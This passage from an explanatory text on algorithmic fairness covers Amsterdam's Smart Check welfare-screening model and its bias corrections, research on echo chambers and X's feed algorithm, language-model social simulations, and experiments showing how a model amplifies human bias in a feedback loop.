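Amsterdam had once scored welfare applicants with a "Fraud Scorecard" that used their education, neighbourhood, sex and whether they had children.

While building Smart Check, the city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with software. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. But a flag counted as wrong only if investigators found nothing, so this evidence depends on the investigators being fair. If they were quicker to find fault with foreigners, some wrong flags against foreigners would have been counted as correct.

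### The design

Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. In simplified form,

score = starting value + f₁(assets) + f₂(number of addresses) + … + f₁₅(last input)

where each f is a curve fitted to past cases. Staff can therefore see which facts raised an applicant's score and by how much, which most machine learning models don't allow. The 15 inputs included income, assets, housing and earlier benefits. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and also avoided proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

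The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the records left out applicants who had never aroused suspicion. The city also admitted that the label the model learned to predict, whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation.

Officials then had to choose a measure of fairness. They chose the *false positive share*:

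false positive share = people wrongly flagged in a group / everyone in the group

The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. This measure differs from the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications are in order. For example, one group of 1,000 applicants might have 900 correct applications and another group of the same size 600. If the city wrongly investigates 90 people in each, it satisfies its own measure, but someone with a correct application runs a 10 percent risk of investigation in the first group and a 15 percent risk in the second. The city had to accept some conflict between measures of fairness, as in the COMPAS dispute.

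The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the project and approved it, but a council of welfare recipients and their advocates did not approve it.

### The first test and the repair

In May 2022 the city tried the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. Lighthouse Reports found that, overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

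Leaving out nationality had not been enough, as Johnson's argument about proxies would predict. So the city changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. In the standard version,

weight = number of cases expected if nationality made no difference / actual number of cases

For example, suppose the records contain 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 400 of the first group and 600 of the second. If nationality made no difference, each group would have 500. Each Western applicant with a problem is counted as 1.25 cases, and each non-Western one as 0.83. The weights are reversed for applicants without a problem. A model trained on the weighted records no longer learns that problems are more common in one group.

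This approach avoids a legal difficulty that came up with bail and college admissions. The city used nationality to prepare the training data, but the finished model never received an applicant's nationality, so nobody faced a different cut-off because of it. The repair also made the model more accurate if the records differed because investigators had been harsher on non-Western applicants, since the weights then removed some of that bias. But if those applicants really had made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in their second language, the weights hid a real difference. Nobody could tell from the records alone which explanation was right.

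In tests, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and internal testing suggested the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still wrongly flagged more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

### The live pilot

The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The City of Amsterdam dates it from April to August on its project page, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The table shows which groups caseworkers and the model wrongly flagged more often at each stage.

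| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, tested on past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the live pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. The journalists also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

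A gap of 22 percent is more likely to arise by chance if the model rarely flagged people wrongly. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of men and 12.2 percent of women. The standard error of that difference would be about 1.6 percentage points, so the gap of 2.2 points could easily be chance. If the figures were 30 and 36.6 percent, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The city called its bias analysis inconclusive, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

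The accounts also disagree about whether the model performed well. The journalists found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and that investigating those people was barely more likely to uncover a real problem. The City of Amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives.

Part of the trouble is that the pilot had no proper comparison group. Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports explains that the model had fully replaced caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two. The city's public description of the system, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, may explain the discrepancy. Enforcement staff checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation, but they didn't choose applications independently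 of the model. The city could have had caseworkers screen every application without seeing the model's flags, then compared the two sets.

### Why the repair may have failed

The training records were very different from the applications the model had to screen. Investigators had found problems in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the wider population. This matters because a model learns how common problems are from its training data. If applications with and without problems otherwise look the same as before, the correction is

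true odds = odds implied by the score × (real odds of a problem / odds in the training data)

A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. If half the training cases had problems, but only 7 percent of new applications do, the true odds are 1.27 × (0.07/0.93), or about 0.10. An applicant who only just reached the cut-off would then have roughly a 9 percent chance of a real problem instead of 56 percent. This estimate is rough, since the people caseworkers had picked out were presumably unusual in other ways too, but it shows how a cut-off that looks strict on old records can flag far too many new applicants. Lighthouse thought a higher cut-off would have easily solved that part of the problem.

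The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though a change in who applies could cause it. Suppose a repaired model flags people for two reasons, frequent moves and unusual savings, and nobody has both. Among past applicants with nothing wrong, it flags these numbers per hundred:

| | Frequent moves | Unusual savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Group B | 12 | 4 | 16 |

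The model wrongly flags the two groups at equal rates only because two opposite errors cancel. If frequent moves become half as common among new applicants, the same model wrongly flags 2 + 12 = 14 people per hundred in group A and 6 + 4 = 10 in group B, so group A now fares worse.

Overcorrection may explain why the bias reversed for nationality, but it can't alone explain the result, because the bias for sex also reversed and the city had never corrected for sex. The pilot's pattern also matched the caseworkers' pattern, which suggests another possible explanation. Staff decided which flags were wrong, and they may have judged differently once their decisions affected real people. If they cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, any selection method would appear biased against those groups. Nobody has tested this, and chance may account for some of the reversal.

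Amsterdam ran a pilot to check whether its correction for bias still worked in use, which nobody has publicly done for the health-care score. Tests on stored records had been encouraging enough for the city to go ahead, and without the pilot it might have adopted the model permanently.

### Objections from the people it would screen

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, the welfare recipients' body, which had up to 15 members. In March 2022, the council called for the project to stop. It objected to age as a risk factor, to the lack of democratic control, and to the use of so much personal data when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

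Arithmetic gives the last objection some support. Out of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A screen that caught 70 percent of those and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others would produce 21 correct flags and 97 wrong ones. Smart Check was meant to flag serious errors as well as fraud, so a somewhat larger share of its flags should have been correct. Caseworkers face the same problem because they too are looking for something rare.

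In response, the city removed age and several other inputs but continued the project. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had distrusted the project from the start. She and other advocates thought the city should deal with what troubled recipients most: benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for documents, and officials who treated them with suspicion.

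Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought that reweighting could not guarantee fairness. A model can treat two nationalities equally and the two sexes equally and still be unfair to a combination of them. If it wrongly flags 10 of 100 Dutch women, 20 of 100 Dutch men, 20 of 100 migrant women and 10 of 100 migrant men, the rate is 15% for each nationality and each sex. De Zwart expected such biases to be hard to detect, and with 1,600 applications he was surely right, because dividing people into smaller groups leaves fewer in each to compare.

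### Can a model be judged apart from its institution?

De Zwart's larger complaint was that the city should not have been building the model at all. Academics had made the general argument before the pilot. Andrew Selbst and four co-authors argued in 2019 that researchers go wrong when they define fairness inside the software and leave out the people and rules that determine the effects of its output. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2018 that treating bias as a technical puzzle diverts attention from whether a system should exist and who gets to decide. Benjamin's response to the health-care study reflected a similar worry.

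In Amsterdam the harm of a wrong flag came from what investigators could do next. If a flag had led to a phone call offering help with the form, the same model with the same error rates would have harmed wrongly flagged applicants very little. National law also matters, because any breach of the duty to report information counts as fraud in Dutch social security. Reweighting could change who came under suspicion but not how the authorities treated them. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that discriminatory ideas about recipients predated Rotterdam's welfare algorithm, which the city suspended after journalists found it biased. Even the Adviescommissie, a committee that advised the Dutch tax authority on its tests for bias, concluded that a purely technical approach has limits.

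Some evidence suggests that the project did divert attention. City councillors learned of it only in March 2023, after years of work, and were not asked to vote on it. The city later estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to make personal contact with residents. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

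This is a strong argument for settling the policy first, but it doesn't show that measuring the model was pointless. Unless the city investigates every applicant or none, somebody has to choose whom to investigate, and that choice can be more or less fair. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, which treated people equally but was hardly kinder. Work on the model also produced the first figures on caseworkers' bias, which critics of the welfare system could have used.

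### Back to the caseworkers

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. De Koning had wanted about one more year to improve the model. The city council backed Groot Wassink's decision the following April.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the model also meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, and said nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. They are right about the double standard. But according to the journalists' figures, the model led to more investigations without being noticeably better at finding problems, which was reason enough to stop it even if it was no more biased than the people it replaced.

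The city has not revived the model. The model's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use, and Bodaar told the journalists that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The decision did not extend to all algorithms. A month before Groot Wassink stopped the project, the City of Amsterdam (2023) had told its audit office that giving up algorithms completely was neither possible nor desirable, citing uses such as checking whether drivers had paid for parking.

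The city has made slower progress on human bias. It promised a report on such bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, Groot Wassink conceded that the city cannot prevent bias because everyone has it. He listed safeguards such as optional training and a second person to check every decision. The second person can catch an odd decision but will probably miss a small bias that both people share.

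Complaints don't reveal much either. Between 2021 and 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how welfare department staff had treated people, but it did not sort them by type. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description. The City of Amsterdam's *Annotatie voor wethouder Van Buren* (2024), a set of notes for another alderman about discrimination among city staff, acknowledges that changing culture and behaviour was taking longer than the city had expected four and a half years earlier.

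The most promising idea in Groot Wassink's letter is a pilot that adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how common errors are in each group, including among people caseworkers would not have flagged. If men and women made errors equally often, but caseworkers sent twice as many women to investigators, the city would have good evidence of bias. It would also have much better data for training any future model.

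With 500 random checks in each group, the city could miss a moderate difference in error rates. If about 5 percent of applications contained errors, the standard error on that difference would be about 1.4 percentage points. The city would also have to investigate people whom nobody had any reason to suspect.

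## The X feed: echo chambers with and without an algorithm

The systems discussed so far, including Amsterdam's model, judged individual people. Critics of feed algorithms worry instead about echo chambers, and chatbots that agree with their users raise the same concern. As with judges and recruiters, a fair test compares the software with what people do without it. People have always tended to live, work and make friends with others like themselves.

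In 2001 Cass Sunstein, who later co-wrote *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, warned that the internet was letting people restrict themselves to their own points of view. He thought newspapers, broadcasters, workplaces and parks were more likely to expose them to other opinions. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2010), using a measure from research on racial segregation.

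### Political segregation online and offline

For each news outlet, they calculated what share of its audience was conservative, leaving out people in the middle. A person's exposure is the average of that share across the outlets she uses. The *isolation index* is then

isolation = average exposure of conservatives − average exposure of liberals

The index ranges from zero, when everyone uses the same outlet, to 100 points, when conservatives and liberals never use the same one. In 2009 the average conservative's online news came from sites with a 60.6 percent conservative audience. For the average liberal the figure was 53.1 percent, so the index, which is the difference between the two, was 7.5 points.

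For personal contact, the researchers used a 2006 survey that asked people about the politics of their relatives, neighbours, colleagues and friends.

| Setting | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Voluntary associations | 14.5 |
| Work | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
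| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

Sunstein was right that television mixed its audiences better than the internet did, but workplaces and neighbourhoods were more than twice as segregated as online news. Most people got their online news from a few large, fairly centrist sites, and those who visited extreme sites tended to read other things too. Visitors to the website of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the New York Times site.

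The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The survey counted an acquaintance only if the respondent felt fairly sure that person was strongly liberal or strongly conservative, while the website figures included people with milder views. Strong partisans may well associate with like-minded people more than moderates do, and respondents may assume that their friends agree with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro also note that people with different politics can read the same article and draw different conclusions.

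A decade later, one of the two economists still thought echo chambers were rare. In *Social media and political polarization* (2020), a brief for the Swedish think tank SNS, he argued that digital media had become important too recently to be the sole explanation for two decades of change in public attitudes.

Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, matched about 950,000 American Twitter accounts to voter registration records, using data from around 2022. For each person, they calculated the share of the 1,000 nearest voters who supported the same party and the share of followed accounts that leaned the same way. For the median Democrat, the shares were 71 percent among neighbours and 66 percent among followed accounts. For the median Republican, they were 57 and 51 percent. The main exception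 was Republicans over 60, who had a larger like-minded share among the accounts they followed than among their neighbours.

Treating everyone as a supporter of one party or the other puts these figures roughly on the scale of the isolation index. On that assumption, about 49 percent of the accounts the median Republican followed were Democratic, compared with 66 percent for the median Democrat, a gap of 17 points. The same calculation gives 28 points for neighbourhoods. Twitter networks were therefore less segregated than their users' neighbourhoods, but they look considerably more segregated than online news in 2009. The methods are too different to say how much more.

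Both studies measure which sites people visit or which accounts they follow, so neither shows what an algorithm adds.

### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

In a 2015 study, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked at Facebook, tried to separate the effects of users' friends, the platform's ranking and users' own clicks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that what people see depends largely on whom they follow, even when an algorithm ranks the posts.

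As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 percent of the political stories on a platform come from the side a user opposes, but only 30 percent of the stories her friends share do. Ranking reduces this to 28 percent of the stories she sees, and her own choices reduce it to 25 percent of those she opens. Of the total drop of 25 percentage points, her friends account for 20, the algorithm for 2 and her clicks for 3.

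The calculation assumes that she chose her friends without the platform's help. If the algorithm had introduced her to some of them, part of the 20 points would also be due to the algorithm.

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a series of large experiments. In different experiments, they gave users a chronological feed, showed them fewer reshared posts, showed them fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertising. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes, according to the summary in Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The chronological feed did change how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms.

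Feed algorithms may have political effects that these experiments did not detect, because each experiment took something away from people who were already using the platform. If the algorithm had influenced them earlier, removing it for a while might not reverse that influence.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, as Twitter was now called, could choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In "For you", an algorithm reordered those posts, hid some of them, and added others from accounts they did not follow. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore test the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off, without the company's cooperation.

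They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed each person already used. They then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. About 85 percent said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

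The table shows the four resulting groups at the end of the experiment. The figures are percentages, and the last row covers only the 2,387 people whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could collect.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
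| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. People gave 4.7 points more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their views of Zelensky and of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump shifted slightly more. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be chance.

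Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The combined index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the range expected by chance. That experiment had three times as many participants, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference.

### Why the effect lasted

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts barely differed. News organisations accounted for 11.3 percent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7 percent in the chronological feed, while political activists accounted for 27.3 and 21.5 percent, respectively.

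People who had switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. This also changed their chronological feeds, which show only posts from followed accounts. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they still saw posts from accounts the algorithm had probably helped them find.

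This is good evidence that an algorithm can affect what people see after they stop using it. The evidence that it has a lasting effect on their opinions is less direct, because the researchers never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They inferred the effect from two different sets of users instead. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were slightly older and more often had a degree. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these people may have been unusual in ways the survey did not measure, such as wanting more control over what they read.

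The table gives the explanation some further support. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held views similar to those of people who had used it all along, and both groups differed from people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

The result also means that the 2015 Facebook study may have credited some of the algorithm's influence to users' friends.

Nobody has shown that X meant to favour conservatives. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes posts that attract engagement, and that in this setting those posts happened to be more conservative (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026).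 If he is right, the slant is a side effect of the algorithm's target, like the bias in the health-care score. Outside researchers can't confirm this without knowing exactly what X's algorithm predicts and how it weighs those predictions.

### Influence without an echo chamber

Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much hostility they felt towards the other party. Researchers call this hostility *affective polarisation* and usually measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel about each party from 0 to 100.

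The usual theory of echo chambers predicts that an algorithm will show each side more of its own opinions and drive the two apart. The feeds on X only partly fit it. Among the political posts in Democrats' feeds, 5.4 percent were conservative in chronological order and 9.3 percent with the algorithm. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 52.4 and 54.2 percent. The gap between the two groups was therefore 47 points without the algorithm and 45 with it. (These numbers measure the slant of posts, so they are not comparable with the isolation index for news audiences.)

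Democrats saw a narrower range of political views when their feed relied on the accounts they had chosen themselves. About 95 percent of the political posts in that feed were liberal, which most people would call an echo chamber. The algorithm made the feed slightly more mixed, but it also promoted activists from each user's own side more strongly than activists from the other side.

Democrats' opinions barely moved, and the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. If so, the algorithm moved the parties further apart on some issues, even though their supporters did not come to dislike each other more. Seven weeks is also a short time to change party loyalties that people may have held for decades.

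The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm can influence opinions without making feeds more segregated. It doesn't show that X has no echo chambers, or that its algorithm would have the same effect elsewhere. In a country where left-wing posts attracted more engagement, the same kind of ranking might move opinions to the left.

### Simulated users on a simple platform

If people's own choices can produce a one-sided feed, changing the algorithm may do little about it. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, explored this by simulating a small platform with 500 users, each played by a language model. They based the users on respondents to a US election survey, matching their ages, incomes, interests and party loyalties. At each step one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user.

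Like-minded clusters soon formed. The researchers measured them with the E–I index, which compares the number of ties between the parties (E) with the number within them (I):

E–I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

A value of 0 means equal numbers of ties within and between parties, and −1 means that nobody follows anyone from the other party. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 92 percent of ties were within a party. A small group of users attracted most of the attention, and more partisan users had slightly more followers.

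Each user on the basic platform that Larooij and Törnberg tested saw ten posts at a time, five of them popular posts from accounts the user did not follow. The platform therefore already promoted whatever attracted attention, so their conclusion that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms" overstates what they tested.

One of their six redesigns addresses this objection by replacing the popular posts with the most recent ones. The clustering did not decrease, so in this simulation, at least, it did not depend on promoting popular posts. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, but partisan users gained a larger advantage over moderates.

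The other redesigns did little to reduce clustering. Showing people more posts from the other party barely changed whom they followed, and hiding users' biographies or follower counts had little effect either. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning worked best, but it only moved the index to −0.74, which means about 87 percent of ties were still within a party.

Simpler models can produce clusters without any language model. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) simulates 100 people who each hold one of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen person either copies a neighbour's opinion or replaces one of their ties with a tie to someone who agrees with them. When people could pick anyone on the network and changed their ties often enough, the network split into two large camps. When they could pick only friends of friends, as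 many platforms suggest, it broke into many smaller groups and left some people with no ties at all. The algorithm affected how badly the network broke up in this model, but it did not create the tendency to cluster.

Veider and colleagues assumed that people prefer those who agree with them, so the clusters in their model are unsurprising. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, the same preference comes from the language model and may be exaggerated. By Brown and colleagues' measure, only 51 percent of the accounts the median Republican followed on Twitter leaned Republican, and 66 percent of those the median Democrat followed leaned Democratic. The simulated users followed accounts on far more partisan lines. Larooij and Törnberg were not trying to match real figures, but the gap makes it risky to assume that real users would respond to a redesign as weakly as the simulated ones did.

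### How much depends on the wording

Language models can also respond to details that should not matter. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an echo chamber with 100 users and four language models. In one test, the models received the same user descriptions, written either as bullet points or as prose.

With GPT-5.2, the users almost always took the same kind of action, such as replying or reposting, in both versions, but they directed it at the same person only 55 percent of the time. The prose version produced more contact between opposing groups and lowered a measure of clustering by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same measure hardly changed.

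Ye and colleagues did not test Larooij and Törnberg's platform, so their results are a reason for caution rather than a refutation. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and found the same general patterns, so their finding that clusters form is fairly secure within this kind of simulation. Their ranking of the redesigns is less secure. The best one improved the index by 0.10, and rewriting the users' biographies could plausibly matter as much, although the two studies use different measures.

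*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, argues that the checks should be strictest when a simulation is meant to guide policy. This seems right for claims about whether a given redesign would help, especially since researchers have now tested some redesigns on real people.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

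Most of the Meta experiments changed where posts came from or how they were ordered. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed how much hostility people saw. The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted a user's algorithmic feed on X and sent it to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of them.

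The study ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in a parallel one it added more of them. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. The researchers estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American parties. Both uncertainty ranges are wide and only just exclude zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because two separate experiments with opposite treatments produced opposite results of about the same size.

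The extension did not delete any posts, and it did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they reposted. About three-quarters of participants reported no effect on their experience, so few of them are likely to have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

This result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm had no effect on hostility. Turning that algorithm on or off changed the mix of posts only moderately, whereas the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent. The result also suggests why showing people more posts from opponents may not help much. Such a post can make a reader more hostile, and so can an insulting post about opponents from the reader's own side.

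Stray and colleagues ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. They invited researchers to propose better ways of ranking posts, and tested three of the proposals and two designs of their own. One design moved posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion up the feed, and moved insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics. The main analysis covered 9,386 people for up to six months. Most of them used an altered feed on their desktop computers.

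On average, the new rankings lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, and reported somewhat worse experiences. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

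This is a very small improvement, but it lasted much longer than a week. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, partly because their extension did not work on phones and partly because people might write different posts if hostility no longer attracted attention. That is plausible, but only a platform could test it properly.

The two field experiments also make the simulation's results look less discouraging. The experiments measured hostility, while Larooij and Törnberg mainly measured who follows whom. A new ranking might make people somewhat less hostile even if they still mostly follow like-minded people.

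### Changing a feed and undoing its effects

X's users could turn off its algorithm by choosing another tab, which is easier than changing a rule in any of the human institutions discussed so far. But for people who had already been using the algorithm, turning it off had no measurable effect on their opinions over seven weeks.

On X the change reached users, whereas the repaired score in the health-care case may never have reached patients. But the earlier algorithm had probably helped shape the lists of accounts that users followed, and those lists would also affect any new algorithm that used them. A platform that wanted to correct its ranking would have to consider the lasting effects of the old one, much as an employer with a fairer hiring process still has the staff whom the old process selected.

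Studies of people who leave a platform give some indication of what removing followed accounts might do. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook in 2018 and became less polarised. Deactivation removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking, which may be why it had an effect when a chronological feed did not. But it also removes everything else about the platform. A similar experiment in 2020 found only an uncertain effect on support for Trump.

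As a less drastic step, a platform that records how users found the accounts they follow could list the ones its algorithm introduced and ask users whether they want to keep them. None of these experiments tried this. A researcher could randomly choose which users get the list, then check their feeds and opinions several months later.

Many people would probably keep the accounts because they like them. It is also debatable whether there is any harm to undo. An applicant whom St George's rejected because of her name clearly lost something, but a user who now cares more about inflation may think she has just learned more about it. The platform can't restore her earlier opinion, and few people would want it to.

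## Experiments in which people and models pass bias to each other

Turning off X's algorithm did not measurably undo its influence, probably because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. A biased model might also affect the judgments people make on their own. If those judgments then become training data for another model, a small bias could grow each time it passes between people and models.

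In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) looked for such a loop in experiments with 1,401 people. Their main task did not involve race or sex, but every question had a known correct answer, so they could measure the bias at each stage.

### Sad faces and happy faces

Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of twelve faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, and most of this small bias came from the first quarter of the task.

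The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new sets, half of them sad, the model answered "more sad" about 65 percent of the time. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it was 96 percent accurate and almost unbiased.

Next, 50 new people did the task. They worked alone for 150 sets, and after the first few dozen they showed no bias. For another 300 sets they gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and could then change their own. When the model's answer differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time.

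The share of "more sad" responses also rose among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's, from 50.7 percent in the first 50 sets to 61.4 percent in the last 50. These people had lost a small bias through practice and then learned a larger one from the model. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, people followed biased advice about the candidates they were evaluating, but here the bias spread to judgments people made before seeing the model's answer.

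For comparison, people took the model's place. They saw 100 sets with earlier participants' answers and then judged ten new sets alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, not significantly more than the people they had learned from. Another 50 participants then saw these answers and did not become measurably more biased.

The researchers also ran versions in which they misled participants about where the answers came from.

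| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers (points) | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 6.4 | 33% |
| Model | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | Model | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

People were much more willing to change an answer if they thought a machine disagreed with them, whether or not one did. But the answers themselves also mattered. Participants who mistook the model for a person still picked up a bias of about four points, so a human colleague as biased and consistent as the model would probably have had a similar effect. The all-human chain could not test this, because its participants saw answers with a bias of only about five points, drawn from 50 different people.

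People in all four groups ended up no more biased than the answers they had seen. The bias grew when the model learned from people, and people's answers then moved part of the way towards the model's.

### How a model turns 53 percent into 65

A model of this kind gives the answer it estimates to be more likely. Suppose that 35 of 100 sets are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy and 30 are ambiguous. People get the clear ones right and answer "sad" for 60 percent of the ambiguous ones, so they answer "sad" 35 + 18 = 53 times. A model trained on their answers learns that "sad" is the better guess for every ambiguous set, so it answers "sad" 35 + 30 = 65 times.

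Training for accuracy produces this result because always answering "sad" on the hard sets matches 60 percent of the human answers. Answering "sad" at random for 60 percent of those sets, to copy people's mixture of answers, would match only 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²).

If this explanation is right, the same small bias should distort the model more when the training answers are less reliable. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the model on different sets of answers. Bias here is the number of percentage points above the correct 50 percent.

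| Training answers | Accuracy of the answers | Bias in the answers | Bias of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' own | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random, with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The model trained on random answers had nothing else to learn from, so it answered "more sad" every time.

The model trained on participants' answers was five times as biased as the participants but slightly more accurate, at 66 percent against their 63 percent. An organisation that compared the two on accuracy alone would have chosen the model. Participants also had fairly good reason to trust it.

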